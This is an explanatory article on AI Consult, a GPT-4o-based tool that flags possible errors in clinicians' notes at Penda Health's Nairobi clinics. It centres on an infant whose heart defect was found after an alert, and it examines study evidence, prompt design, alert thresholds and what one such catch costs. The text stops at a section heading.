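# Clinical cases caught and missed by AI Consult in Kenyan clinics, including an infant's heart defect

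## The clinics, the tool and the sources of the case reports

AI Consult is a program that checks clinicians' notes for possible mistakes while the patient is still in the clinic. Penda Health, a business that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 23 July 2026, the local station Michigan Public republished a story by the American broadcaster NPR about one of the program's alerts, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Vyonne Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. Then a yellow box appeared on her screen, advising her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, an extra whooshing sound between heartbeats, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect, a fault in the heart's structure present from birth.

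### Clinical officers and Penda Health

Njeri is a clinical officer. Clinical officers in Kenya are not doctors, but they examine, diagnose and treat patients without a doctor present. NPR compares the job to that of an American nurse practitioner. Clinical officers study for three years and then complete a year of supervised internship, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. They deliver most of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

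A clinical officer sees patients of every age with every sort of complaint, often in the same day, and usually decides alone. At Penda, each one works in a separate consultation room, and Agweyu and colleagues write that clinicians in such posts often face complex decisions with no senior colleague to consult. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without specialists for backup. The typical consultation in Penda's clinics during the randomised trial lasted 11 minutes, which is about the same pace for one clinician working without breaks.

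Penda opened in 2012 as a social enterprise for low- and middle-income families. Fifteen of its clinics are in Nairobi County and one is in neighbouring Kiambu. They are open day and night and have laboratories and pharmacies on site. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that many patients come from informal settlements and that the youngest are two days old. In the visits that Korom and colleagues studied, a quarter of the patients were about four or younger, and clinicians at Penda commonly see babies with a fever and a blocked nose.

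OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) puts Penda's visits at nearly half a million a year, while Korom and colleagues use 400,000. The lower number fits the records better, since Penda logged 87,931 visits in the 79 days from 30 January to 18 April 2025, or roughly 1,100 a day. More than 100 clinical officers handle these visits.

Penda is not a typical Kenyan provider, so its results may not apply elsewhere. Kenya's Ministry of Health estimates that only 40% of care in the country meets national recommendations, according to IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private business. Money is part of the reason. MIT Solve's *Clinical Decision Support at Penda Health*, which describes an earlier Penda project, explains that small clinics with little money and an unsteady flow of patients have an incentive to test and prescribe too much, especially antibiotics. Penda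 was also near 40% before it began a long programme of audits, training and software. It introduced AI Consult late in that programme, when its clinicians already had more support than most.

### From reminders to AI Consult

In 2017 Penda moved its notes into Easy Clinic, a cloud-based electronic medical record in which clinicians type up each visit. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees, fixed rules that produced a reminder when a clinician dealt with one of a number of common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that within 12 months Penda's adherence to guidelines rose from the national 40% to over 90%, although other quality work went on at the same time, so the rise can't be credited entirely to the reminders. The trees helped only with the conditions they were written for, and Penda still found a significant gap in how well its clinical officers took histories, made diagnoses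 and managed patients.

After ChatGPT appeared, Penda's chief medical officer, Robert Korom, saw that a language model could cover a far wider range of conditions than any set of rules. Penda introduced version 1 of AI Consult in February 2024. It ran only when the clinician used a button in the record to request a full consultation, a short summary, a management plan or, from September 2024, a critique of the notes. The model returned text that the clinician could use or ignore.

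Estimates of how much clinicians used version 1 differ. Korom and colleagues say that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits. Obong'o and colleagues checked the system logs for all 258,106 visits between 1 February and 1 October 2024 and found that use rose from 4% to 47%, averaging 22% over the period. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, similarly found 46.8% use for July to September, though seven of the 16 clinics had passed 60% by September. The 60% figure in Korom and colleagues' preprint probably describes a later month or the clinics that used the tool most.

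Obong'o and colleagues mapped how clinical officers worked with version 1 and found that they first had to decide whether to press the button at all. A clinician who found the case familiar might well not press it. That is a serious flaw in a safety check, because the dangerous mistakes include ones a clinician feels sure about. Njeri felt sure that the boy had a cold, so under version 1 she would have had little reason to consult the tool.

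With version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, clinicians no longer have to request advice. The tool runs in the background of every visit and responds as the clinician fills in the record. A green alert means no concern, a yellow alert means a moderate concern that the clinician may open, and a red alert means a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician makes the final decision in all three cases. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the main change was in when the advice arrived and whether clinicians had to request it. From here on, AI Consult means version 2 unless otherwise stated.

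### Where the cases come from

Accounts of individual visits come mainly from NPR's story and a preprint that Korom and colleagues released in July 2025, ahead of journal publication. The randomised trial adds few accounts, but its figures help put them in context.

In a story about the trial, NPR's reporter used Njeri's visit to show what the tool could do. The visit took place "a few months" before the story ran. Both studies had stopped enrolling patients by mid-July 2025, a year before the story, so the boy is almost certainly in neither. The evidence for his case is Njeri's account to NPR.

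The preprint describes the rollout study. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of its 15 Nairobi County clinics. For the other clinicians, the tool ran in shadow mode, storing its alerts without showing them. Penda and OpenAI then compared the two groups to learn whether the tool reduced clinical errors. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in the preprint, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579, an unimportant difference. OpenAI's web page gives the first group as 20,859, so somebody seems to have swapped two digits.

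That study contains two kinds of case. Some are worked examples that show a clinician's original note beside the alert and the corrected note. OpenAI's page also includes a worked example. The other cases come from patient safety reports, which Penda's staff file internally when a patient is harmed, may have been harmed, or narrowly avoids harm. Penda's quality team reviewed the 12 reports from the study period to assess whether AI Consult had contributed to the harm in each case or could have prevented it.

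The randomised trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the rollout study ended, and enrolled patients until 16 July. PATH (2025), a non-profit global health organisation, had announced it in March, with partners at the University of Birmingham and the Kenya Paediatric Research Consortium and a target of 9,000 participants. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers across all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They tested whether the tool reduced treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed an unplanned escalation of care or had a safety event. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026.

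Version 1 has its own published case reports. Agweyu and colleagues describe several visits in their safety study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, for which a panel of physicians read 1,469 records from July to September 2024. These cases show how the model's advice can go right or wrong, but the clinicians in them had asked for the advice.

### Who paid, and who has a stake

OpenAI, which sells the model inside AI Consult, paid for the rollout study and helped with the analysis and writing. Of the preprint's 18 authors, ten worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI also advised Penda on the tool's further development and selected the 108 physicians who graded a sample of the visits for errors. Those physicians did not know which visits had involved AI Consult or what the study was about, which protects against bias in the grades but not in the choice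 of worked examples. Penda's own staff judged whether the tool had played a part in the safety reports.

The trial was more independent of both companies. The Gates Foundation funded it and PATH sponsored it, and Agweyu and colleagues state that the funder had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which patients counted as treatment failures, using summaries that did not show whether the clinician had used the tool. However, Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, the first two authors of the rollout preprint and also authors of the trial, hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda developed AI Consult, though Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered this support. OpenAI had no part in the trial. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and the trial's senior author, told NPR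 about working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

The Gates Foundation also funds NPR's global health team. NPR discloses this in its story and says that it alone is responsible for the content. The story also reports that the trial found no evidence of better outcomes for patients, which a promotional piece would probably leave out.

The cases are still worth considering, but Korom and Kiptinness co-wrote all four research papers on AI Consult mentioned so far, and every study published so far of visits involving the tool has come from a group linked to Penda or PATH. Outsiders may soon be able to check more, since Agweyu and colleagues have promised to release the notes, alerts and expert scores for 2,000 of the trial's visits within a year of publication.

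### How a visit becomes a published case

Even if every account is accurate, the published visits are not a representative sample. During the rollout, Penda's clinical leaders searched for visits in which a clinician had received a red alert and acted on it, and discussed them in staff training to show how the tool had improved care. Korom and colleagues say the purpose was to win over clinicians who were ignoring the alerts. This was a sensible way to teach, but the cases are weaker as evidence because the leaders chose ones in which the change looked to them like an improvement. Their search left out visits with a mistaken alert, visits in which the clinician dismissed good advice, and visits in which no alert came when one should have.

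Penda's clinics handle 400,000 visits a year, so even rare events would produce many striking cases. If, for illustration, AI Consult saved one patient in every 10,000 visits from a grave mistake, there would be 40 cases a year as striking as the boy's. If it also led clinicians into grave mistakes at the same rate, there would be 40 of those, and a reader who saw only the rescues would badly misjudge the balance. A single good case shows that the tool can prevent a grave mistake but gives almost no information about how often it does.

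A random sample gives every visit in the pool the same chance of selection, whether it went well, badly or uneventfully. Korom and colleagues used a random sample of 5,666 visits to measure errors. The 1,469 records from version 1 were also drawn at random, and the physicians who reviewed them found some harmful advice and a good deal of helpful advice. But that sample was limited to visits in which the clinician had asked for the full consultation, and such requests made up just 15% of all uses of the tool between February and the start of October 2024.

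Random samples have limits too, because they tend to miss cases like Njeri's. A few thousand visits may include hardly any babies with an undiagnosed heart defect, and the physicians who grade the sample see only the notes. If the clinician never listened to the chest, or listened and missed the murmur, the record will look like that of any other baby with a cold. A detailed case report is often the only evidence of such rare events, so the individual visits are worth reading closely despite how they were found.

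The patient safety reports skew toward failures, the opposite of the training examples. Any member of Penda's staff can file one, and many start with the customer service team after a patient has come to harm. Some failures still go unreported. If Njeri had sent the boy home and another hospital had found the defect a year later, Penda might never have heard about it or filed a report.

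## How AI Consult reads a note and chooses an alert

AI Consult's only information about a patient is what Penda's staff enter in the electronic medical record. It can't listen to a chest, look at a rash or see that a baby is struggling to breathe. It checks the record for gaps, contradictions and worrying findings, so what it catches depends on what the clinician has typed and when.

### One call, step by step

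A clinician at Penda fills in the record roughly in the order of the visit: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. When the clinician finishes typing in one of these fields and clicks elsewhere, the record software sends the relevant parts of the current record to GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers. The system first removes names, contact details and national identification numbers, according to Agweyu and colleagues. The model returns one colour, a reason for it and an action for the clinician to consider, which the software displays. The clinician can keep typing while waiting for the result.

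Each request starts a new conversation with the model and contains a prompt (a set of standing instructions) and the patient's data. Korom and colleagues describe both parts in an appendix to their preprint. There are five prompts, one for each stage of the visit, and the patient data grow from stage to stage.

| Stage | What the model receives | Example of a red alert in the prompts |
|---|---|---|
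| Complaint and vital signs | Age, sex, details such as pregnancy if recorded, vital signs, main complaint | Headache, blurred vision and very high blood pressure late in pregnancy |
| Clinical notes | All of the above, plus the clinician's notes | No abdominal examination in a possible appendicitis |
| Tests | All of the above, plus tests and results | A stool test as the only test for severe chest pain |
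| Diagnosis | All of the above, plus the diagnosis | A simple bladder infection as the diagnosis when fever and flank pain suggest a kidney infection |
| Treatment | All of the above, plus medicines and referrals | No fluids for a severely dehydrated child |

The vital signs are temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, which is the share of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use. Penda groups weight, height and arm circumference with them. Arm circumference is a quick check for malnutrition in young children, and clinicians record it as red, yellow or green. These colours are separate from the alert colours, so a child can have a green arm measurement and a red alert.

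The model has no memory of its earlier calls. If a clinician dismisses a warning about a patient's pulse, the next request will include the pulse but not the warning. The list of inputs also doesn't include notes from previous visits. A heart problem that another clinician noted a year ago will reach the model only if today's clinician writes it down again.

The model receives examination findings as text. One of the sample notes in the preprint includes the phrase "s1s2 heard no murmur", which means the clinician heard the two normal heart sounds and nothing extra. Almost the same phrase appears in three of the six sample visits. Each clinician may have listened carefully, or some may have typed a familiar phrase out of habit, and the model can't tell which. If a clinician misses a murmur and types "no murmur", the tool can help only if something else in the record looks wrong, such as a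 fast pulse.

Conversely, the model may return a red alert for a missing examination when a clinician has checked a child's neck for stiffness, found nothing and forgotten to write it down. If the clinician responds by adding a line to the notes, the record improves but the child's care stays the same. It is therefore hard to tell from the notes alone whether an alert changed what happened to the patient.

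### What Penda tells the model

GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and Penda did not train it further for this job. Everything specific to Penda is in the prompts, which are written in ordinary English. Each prompt first tells the model that it is a decision support system for a clinic, and most mention that the clinic is in Nairobi and staffed by clinical officers. The prompt then defines green, yellow and red for that stage of the visit and adds rules for particular situations. It ends with a few invented patient records, each with the answer Penda wants. These records, called few-shot examples, show the model where to draw the line between colours more precisely than a definition can.

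Some of the rules adapt the model to Kenyan practice. At the tests stage, Penda tells it not to fault a clinician for leaving out a scan that only a hospital could do. The treatment prompt includes the volumes of fluid to give a dehydrated child, based on international guidelines. For example, a child with some dehydration should get 75 millilitres of oral rehydration solution per kilogram over four hours. The prompt also lists the preferred antibiotics for urinary infections and rules out cotrimoxazole as a first choice because of its role in managing tuberculosis.

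Other rules seem to have been added to correct mistakes. One specifies that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin, a type of antibiotic with similar-sounding names. Presumably the model had confused the two, and a clinician had received a warning about an antibiotic that nobody had prescribed. Another rule directs the model to look for severity and duration in the notes, because the complaint field automatically contains the words "Severity and duration: Not recorded". A general model needs to be given such details about a particular clinic's software and medicines.

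The diagnosis prompt is particularly strict about missing diagnoses. Penda gives the example of a patient with a cough whose blood test shows a high white cell count and anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin or red blood cells. A diagnosis of bronchitis may fit the cough, but leaving anaemia off the list of diagnoses "should result as a red flag until that is addressed". The same applies to leaving off malnutrition when a child's weight or arm measurement shows it.

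An alert's colour depends on how well the clinician has handled the case, not on how sick the patient is. Appendicitis can kill within days, yet Penda wants only a yellow alert if the clinician has diagnosed it and the findings are plausible but inconclusive. The alert should advise the clinician to confirm the diagnosis or refer the patient. This clinician has already seen the danger, unlike the one who wrote "bronchitis" and overlooked the anaemia. The number of red alerts therefore can't be used to count patients in danger.

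### Missing and abnormal vital signs

Penda's instructions for the first stage call for a red alert if the complaint and vital signs together suggest an emergency, or if the clinician has recorded no vital signs. The alert should be yellow if only some of the essential vital signs are missing, if the complaint is worrying, such as chest pain, but the vital signs don't clearly point to an emergency, or if there are "mild abnormalities that need follow-up but are not emergent". It should be green only if all the relevant measurements are present and nothing suggests immediate danger.

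The essential measurements depend on the patient. For adults they are temperature, pulse, blood pressure, height and weight, with oxygen saturation recommended if the complaint involves breathing. For children under 12, only temperature and pulse are essential. Penda recommends an arm measurement between six months and five years, and instructs the model not to request one outside that range without a specific reason. Pulse is therefore one of only two vital signs that the model should always treat as essential for a four-month-old.

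The prompt has no table of normal pulse rates, even though a rate that is normal for a baby would be alarming in a resting adult. It does include examples of dangerously high blood pressure, such as 180/110 in a patient with a severe headache. But none of its four sample patients is a baby, and pulse is not the reason for the alert in any of them. The model therefore has to rely on its general training to recognise a fast pulse in an infant. That may work well most of the time, since normal ranges for children are standard textbook material. But because Penda left the cut-off to the model, nobody can look it up in the prompt.

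The instructions contradict themselves on breathing complaints. They list a breathing complaint with no record of either oxygen saturation or breathing rate as a yellow situation. A few lines later, Penda says that a missing breathing rate or oxygen saturation in such a patient should trigger red. One of the samples supports the stricter rule. A four-year-old boy has a cough and difficulty breathing, and his oxygen saturation is a healthy 99%, but the correct answer is red because nobody has recorded his breathing rate. Two similar children could plausibly get different colours, which matters because a clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can leave a yellow one unopened.

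In the prompt for clinical notes, Penda tells the model to judge whether the notes are complete and consistent, and not to expect test results yet. Missing vital signs matter if the complaint makes them essential, so chest pain without basic vital signs gets a red alert. Abnormal vital signs have no rule of their own at this stage, but they matter when they conflict with the notes, as when the clinician writes "no fever" for a patient whose temperature is 40°C, or when they make a missing examination more serious.

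Penda's sample red alert for this stage shows how that can happen. A four-year-old boy has had a high fever and a severe headache for two days. He is lethargic, and the notes mention paracetamol but no examination of his neck or nervous system. The model should return a red alert with an instruction to check at once for signs of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The model can't diagnose meningitis from this note, but his symptoms and temperature call for an examination, so the clinician has to examine him and make the diagnosis. An alert that prompts a clinician to go back and listen to a baby's heart works the same way.

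The model checks abnormal vital signs again at the diagnosis stage, when it compares the clinician's diagnosis with the rest of the record and looks for anything the diagnosis doesn't explain. The problem with this timing is that the clinician may have already told the parent what is wrong.

### Choosing when to interrupt

Penda first considered running the model only when the patient was about to go elsewhere in the clinic, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. This would have required fewer calls to the model, and the notes would have been more complete. But in testing, the advice arrived too late. The clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. If the tool ran too early, it would flag things the clinician was just about to type. As a compromise, it runs when the clinician leaves a field, because by then they have finished that part of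 the record and probably haven't acted on it yet.

This approach had a bug that Penda caught before the rollout. If a red pop-up about vital signs appeared while a clinician was typing the notes, clicking to acknowledge it moved the cursor out of the notes field. The software then treated the notes as finished and sent them to the model. Because the half-written notes had serious gaps, the model returned another red alert, and acknowledging that one could start the cycle again. Engineers changed the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a call to the model.

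A better trigger couldn't help clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had left the room. Korom and colleagues found that some were used to working this way, and their patients might already have collected their medicines by the time the model checked the prescription. Penda coached clinicians to type during the visit and wait for the alert before moving on, which was a major change for some of them. If other clinics adopt the software without the coaching, good advice may often come too late.

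Penda also had to decide how serious a problem should be before the tool interrupted the clinician. In early tests, the model gave too many red alerts for details missing from the patient's history. The questions were reasonable, but answering them all would have required much longer histories than clinicians normally write. Penda raised the threshold for red alerts and instructed the model, "do not trigger Red over missing tangential information", giving the example of a sexual history for a patient with a mild sore throat. Some useful questions now presumably appear only in yellow alerts, or not at all. Penda accepted this because clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them, including the important ones.

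Penda made similar changes after the launch, when clinicians complained about requests for tests that their clinics didn't offer. OpenAI mentions alerts about missing blood pressure in children, which Penda doesn't routinely measure. The published prompt now includes an instruction not to expect blood pressure readings for children under 12, most likely as a result. Penda made these fixes during the first month of the rollout study, so clinicians with access to AI Consult had a less settled tool that month than in the study's main period, which began in March.

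Penda also changed the display. Its first design had only red pop-ups, so it had no good way to mention moderate problems without stopping the clinician. Penda then added the yellow alert, a ringing bell that opens a message when the clinician clicks on it. The NPR story on Michigan Public's site also explains yellow as "click me", although it says that a yellow box popped up on Njeri's screen. Unless Penda has changed the display since the preprint, Njeri probably had to open the message herself, and a clinician in a hurry might not have done so.

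The green tick shows clinicians that they can move on. Without it, an empty screen could mean either that the model had found nothing or that it was still working, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. But a clinician may take the tick as confirmation that the patient is fine, when it means only that the model found no serious problem in the text it received.

In the trial, clinicians could also copy parts of the model's suggestions into the record. This saves typing, but the next call then treats the copied words as part of the clinician's own notes. A well-written note may therefore reflect the tool's wording as well as the clinician's thinking.

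All this depends on a quick response. In the first month of the rollout, Penda's staff watched clinicians in every clinic and found that many alerts were arriving late. Tests before launch had missed the problem because the delay grew with the number of clinicians using the tool at once. The system was handling more than 8,000 calls a day for about 1,100 visits, or at least seven calls per visit. That is more than the number of stages because changing an entry sets off another call. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. When Penda surveyed clinicians in April 2025 about possible improvements, some still mentioned speed.

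### Shadow mode

In the rollout study's shadow mode, AI Consult still made a call when the clinician left a field, but it stored the colour, reason and action instead of showing them.

Penda needed shadow mode for a fair comparison. Suppose clinicians with AI Consult finish 20% of their visits with a red alert unresolved. That figure means little unless it is compared with how often clinicians without AI Consult would have finished with one. Clinicians also correct some mistakes without help, for instance when a test result leads them to change the diagnosis. Shadow mode lets Penda count these corrections and subtract them from the apparent effect of the alerts.

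Shadow mode can't show whether the alerts were right, since the same model produces them in both groups. If clinicians who see the alerts learn to write the phrases the model checks for, they will get fewer red alerts even if they treat patients exactly as before. An independent reader has to judge the care itself. In shadow mode, the system may also store a correct warning that the treating clinician never sees. In the randomised trial, Penda disabled the tool for the comparison group.

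### The model and its settings

OpenAI says the rollout study used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues list a "May 2025 release" for the trial. But the trial enrolled its first patients on 22 April, so a model released in May can't have checked their notes. Either Penda changed models soon after the trial began or the date is wrong. The discrepancy probably made little difference to the results, but it would matter to anyone trying to reproduce a particular alert.

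The trial set the model's temperature to 0.1. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most probable choice. At a temperature of 1, a word that is twice as probable as another gets picked twice as often. At 0.1, it gets picked about 1,000 times as often, because the ratio is raised to the tenth power. The same note should produce the same colour almost every time.

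Consistency is useful in a safety check, but it can hide the model's uncertainty. If the model gives yellow twice the probability of red, a low temperature means the clinician will nearly always see yellow, with no sign that the choice was close. A low temperature also doesn't make the answer more accurate, because a model that misreads a certain kind of note will misread it the same way each time.

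The trial also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). That is roughly 750 English words, far more than a short reason and action need. The trial left top-p, a setting that can exclude unlikely words, at 1.0, which excludes none. The model cost an average of four US cents per patient.

Penda chose GPT-4o because it responded quickly and learned well from a few examples. It decided against a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models do better on difficult medical questions, but Penda judged that a slower answer would often arrive after the clinician had moved on. They add that stronger OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, were not available during the study. The choice seems sensible for most visits, since noticing an unnecessary antibiotic or a missing pulse reading doesn't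 take long deliberation. It is more likely to harm the rare patient whose symptoms fit together only after some thought.

No published source identifies the model Penda runs now. NPR's July 2026 story mentions GPT-4o only when describing the trial, and Penda can switch models without rebuilding the tool. Njeri's alert may therefore have come from a newer model than either study used. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for their time.

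Outsiders can examine the tool more closely than most commercial medical software. The trial's full prompt is public, and Penda and its record supplier, EasyClinic, offer a working demonstration copy for up to three years after the trial's publication. The copy costs $700 to set up and up to $500 a month to host, and users must sign an agreement. A researcher could enter the same baby's record repeatedly, raising the pulse a few beats each time, to find the rate at which the alert changes from green to yellow.

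## The infant with a heart defect

Njeri thought the four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose came from a cold. AI Consult then showed a yellow alert with advice to check his heart. The reason was his high pulse, according to the NPR story on Michigan Public's site. Njeri heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the heart defect and started him on medicines. He may also need surgery.

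AI Consult did only a small part of this. Somebody at the clinic had to take the boy's pulse and type it into the record. The model picked out that number and suggested an examination, but NPR doesn't say that it named a heart defect or any other diagnosis. Njeri took the advice, recognised the sound and decided that a specialist should see the boy, and the specialist made the diagnosis. Clinicians are free to leave yellow alerts unopened, and this one would have had no effect if Njeri had done so.

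NPR's account, in which Njeri thinks of a cold and then sees the alert, does not show at what point in the visit the alert appeared. If it came after the vital signs, she had probably not examined the boy yet and might have listened to his heart anyway. If it came after she had typed her notes or entered a cold as the diagnosis, she had probably finished examining him and went back because of the alert.

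NPR also doesn't report the boy's pulse or temperature, the full wording of the alert, or what Njeri had written in her notes. It doesn't name the defect or the medicines, or say how the boy is doing now. The visit happened too late for either study to cover it, and the model behind the alert is unknown. The missing pulse matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether the model detected something unusual or flagged an ordinary feverish baby.

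### Pulse and fever at four months

A healthy baby's heart beats about twice as fast as an adult's. *Heart rate and respiratory rate in predicting risk of serious bacterial infection* (Wittmann, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) followed feverish children at a London emergency department. Among infants from three months to a year old, the median pulse was 168 beats a minute on arrival. It was 147 about two hours later, when most of the children had cooled down, and the middle half of the infants were between 135 and 158. The later figures are a rough guide to the normal pulse of a baby the boy's age, although these infants were still ill and in a hospital.

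Published charts differ on what pulse is normal for an infant. *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database* puts the median for infants 9 to 16 beats a minute above an earlier set of values, and the 95th centile, the rate that only 5% of infants exceed, 13 to 24 beats above. The upper limit in Pediatric Advanced Life Support, an American resuscitation guideline, is higher still. A pulse of 170 could therefore be normal on one chart and high on another. Penda's prompt left the cut-off to the model, so the boy's alert could have reflected any of these charts or none of them.

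Fever makes an infant's pulse harder to interpret. Bae, Kim and Lee (2020), in *Distribution of Pediatric Vital Signs in the Emergency Department*, built their charts from about 1.45 million pulse readings and left out every child with a temperature of 38°C or more. In London, the median temperature across all ages fell by 1.1°C between the two measurements, while the infants' median pulse fell by 21 beats. Some of the drop in pulse probably came from babies calming down after the journey and the first examination, but a feverish baby's pulse clearly needs a different standard from that of a baby without a fever.

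Wittmann and colleagues compared two such standards and found that 80% of the feverish children had a fast pulse on arrival by fixed limits for each age, but only 18% were above the 90th centile on a chart that also allowed for temperature. Both shares are probably higher than a Nairobi clinic would find, because the study took only children with at least one warning sign of serious illness, and a fast pulse can itself be one. Even so, if the model applied a fixed limit to the boy, it would also have judged the pulse to be fast in most feverish babies who came in.

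A fast pulse is also a poor guide to why a child is ill. After the fever had come down, 30% of the London children with a serious bacterial infection still had a fast pulse by the fixed limits, and so did 30% of those without one. Wittmann and colleagues didn't look for heart defects, and they excluded children who regularly saw specialists, but there is no obvious reason to expect the pulse to be much better at identifying defects. A large defect can speed up the heart by making it work harder, but a small one usually doesn't, and fever, crying and dehydration often speed it up too.

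NPR's account fits two explanations of the boy's fast pulse. His fever may have been the only cause, in which case the model gave good advice and the examination found an unrelated defect. Or his heart may already have been struggling, in which case the pulse was a sign of the defect.

### Murmurs and defects

The murmur was better evidence than the pulse, but most murmurs in children are harmless sounds of blood flowing through a normal heart. Doshi (2018), in *Innocent Heart Murmur*, writes that virtually every child has one at some point and that fewer than 1% of children's murmurs are a sign of disease. *Parental anxiety levels before and after pediatric cardiology evaluation with echocardiography* gives a lower estimate of how many children have one, 50% to 80%, and adds that doctors can't always tell a harmless murmur from a dangerous one by examination alone. Specialists usually settle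 the question with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart.

A murmur is much more worrying in newborns. *Congenital heart disease diagnosed with echocardiogram in newborns with asymptomatic cardiac murmurs* reviews studies in which 0.6% to 8.6% of apparently well newborns had a murmur, and 2.6% to 74% of those with a murmur had a heart defect. The second range is so wide that the share with a defect must depend heavily on who listens, when they listen and which babies they send for a scan.

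The boy was too old for the newborn figures and much younger than the schoolchildren in many studies of harmless murmurs. Njeri was right to refer him. Karatza, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues (2019), in *Congenital Heart Disease in Asymptomatic Neonates with Extra-Cardiac Malformations and Genetic Disorders*, recommend readily referring newborns with murmurs, and a clinic without a heart scanner can do little else for a four-month-old. They also warn that a baby can have a heart defect without a murmur.

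Heart defects are among the more common birth defects. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Global birth prevalence of congenital heart defects 1970–2017*, pooled 260 studies covering 130 million births and found 9.4 defects per 1,000 births in 2010–2017, the most recent period. *Global, regional, and national burden of congenital heart disease, 1990–2017* estimates 17.9 per 1,000 for 2017. Estimates vary so much partly because careful scans find tiny holes that would never cause trouble. *Automated analysis of heart sound signals in screening for structural heart disease* gives 75 per 1,000 for all defects but only six per 1,000 for moderate or severe ones. The figure of six is the most useful here because a defect that needs medicines and perhaps surgery is unlikely to be tiny.

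Liu and colleagues found a reported rate of only 2.3 per 1,000 in Africa, about a quarter of the rate elsewhere. They had just four African studies, and they think poor access to care is the most likely reason for the low rate. If they are right, most African children with heart defects never receive a diagnosis.

The most common defect, about a third of the total, is a hole in the wall between the heart's two lower chambers. Many small holes close without treatment. A large one lets too much blood into the lungs at high pressure, which can damage their blood vessels until closing the hole no longer helps, a condition called Eisenmenger's syndrome. *Congenital Heart Disease in East Africa* (Jivanji, Lubega and colleagues, 2019) reports that several patients in the region have developed irreversible damage from defects that were harmless at first, because nobody found them early.

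Some defects are much more urgent because they leave a baby dependent on a blood vessel that normally closes soon after birth. Jivanji and colleagues write that children with these defects rarely survive in sub-Saharan Africa. The boy had reached four months, so he probably did not have one. The medicines suggest that his defect was not trivial either, since a specialist would normally just monitor a small hole.

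### What one catch might cost

Suppose 1,000 feverish infants come to clinics like Penda's, none of them with a known heart defect. How many alerts and examinations would it take to find one? No study has measured this, so the example below combines the London figures with assumptions. The assumptions are:

- Three of the 1,000 have a moderate or severe defect that nobody has found. This is half of the six per 1,000 births, to allow for poor detection in Kenya.
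- All three have a pulse above the fixed limit, and on average half of them are above the temperature-adjusted one.
- The clinician opens every alert and listens to the heart.
- Two-thirds of the babies with a defect have a murmur that the clinician can hear.
- One in ten of the other babies has a harmless murmur.

| | Fixed pulse limit | Limit adjusted for temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and heart examinations | 800 | 180 |
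| Defects found | 2 | 1 |
| Harmless murmurs heard | 80 | 18 |
| Examinations per defect found | 400 | 180 |
| Harmless murmurs per defect found | 40 | 18 |

At a minute each, 400 examinations would take one clinician less than seven hours, and 180 would take three. Checking all 1,000 infants with the model would cost $40, at the trial's average of four cents a patient.

Referrals are a bigger problem. With the fixed limit, the clinicians would hear 40 harmless murmurs for every defect they found. If they referred every baby with a murmur, as Njeri did with this one, 40 families would worry and pay for a specialist unnecessarily for every family that needed one. *Automated analysis of heart sound signals in screening for structural heart disease* cites estimates that up to 90% of first visits to child heart clinics are for harmless murmurs, so this is already a problem without AI. Clinicians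 could partly address it by bringing the fever down and counting the pulse again, which in London cut the share of children above the fixed limit from 80% to 30%. An electronic stethoscope with software that analyses the murmur could also help. AI Consult can't do this analysis because it reads only text.

The fixed limit is also only slightly more efficient than listening to every infant's heart. If clinicians examined the hearts of all 1,000 infants and ignored the pulse, they would find the same two defects, with 500 examinations per defect instead of 400. An alert that appeared for four in five feverish babies would effectively be a reminder to use the stethoscope. Such a reminder could still be useful at the end of a long shift, but Penda could provide it with a line of text in the record, and clinicians might soon stop reading it.

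The results depend most on how many defects other people have already found. *Automated analysis of heart sound signals* reports that only about 10% of children with significant defects leave the maternity hospital undiagnosed. At that rate, the 1,000 infants would include 0.6 undiagnosed defects instead of three, and each catch would take 2,000 examinations with the fixed limit or 900 with the adjusted one. The same alert therefore catches several times as many defects per examination where newborns get poor heart checks.

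Clinicians would do many of these examinations anyway, because listening to the chest is a normal part of examining a feverish baby. If half the babies would have had their hearts checked without an alert, then the alerts account for only half the examinations and half the defects found. The number of examinations per defect found would stay the same, but the alerts would add at most one diagnosis per 1,000 infants.

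### Whether he would have gone home

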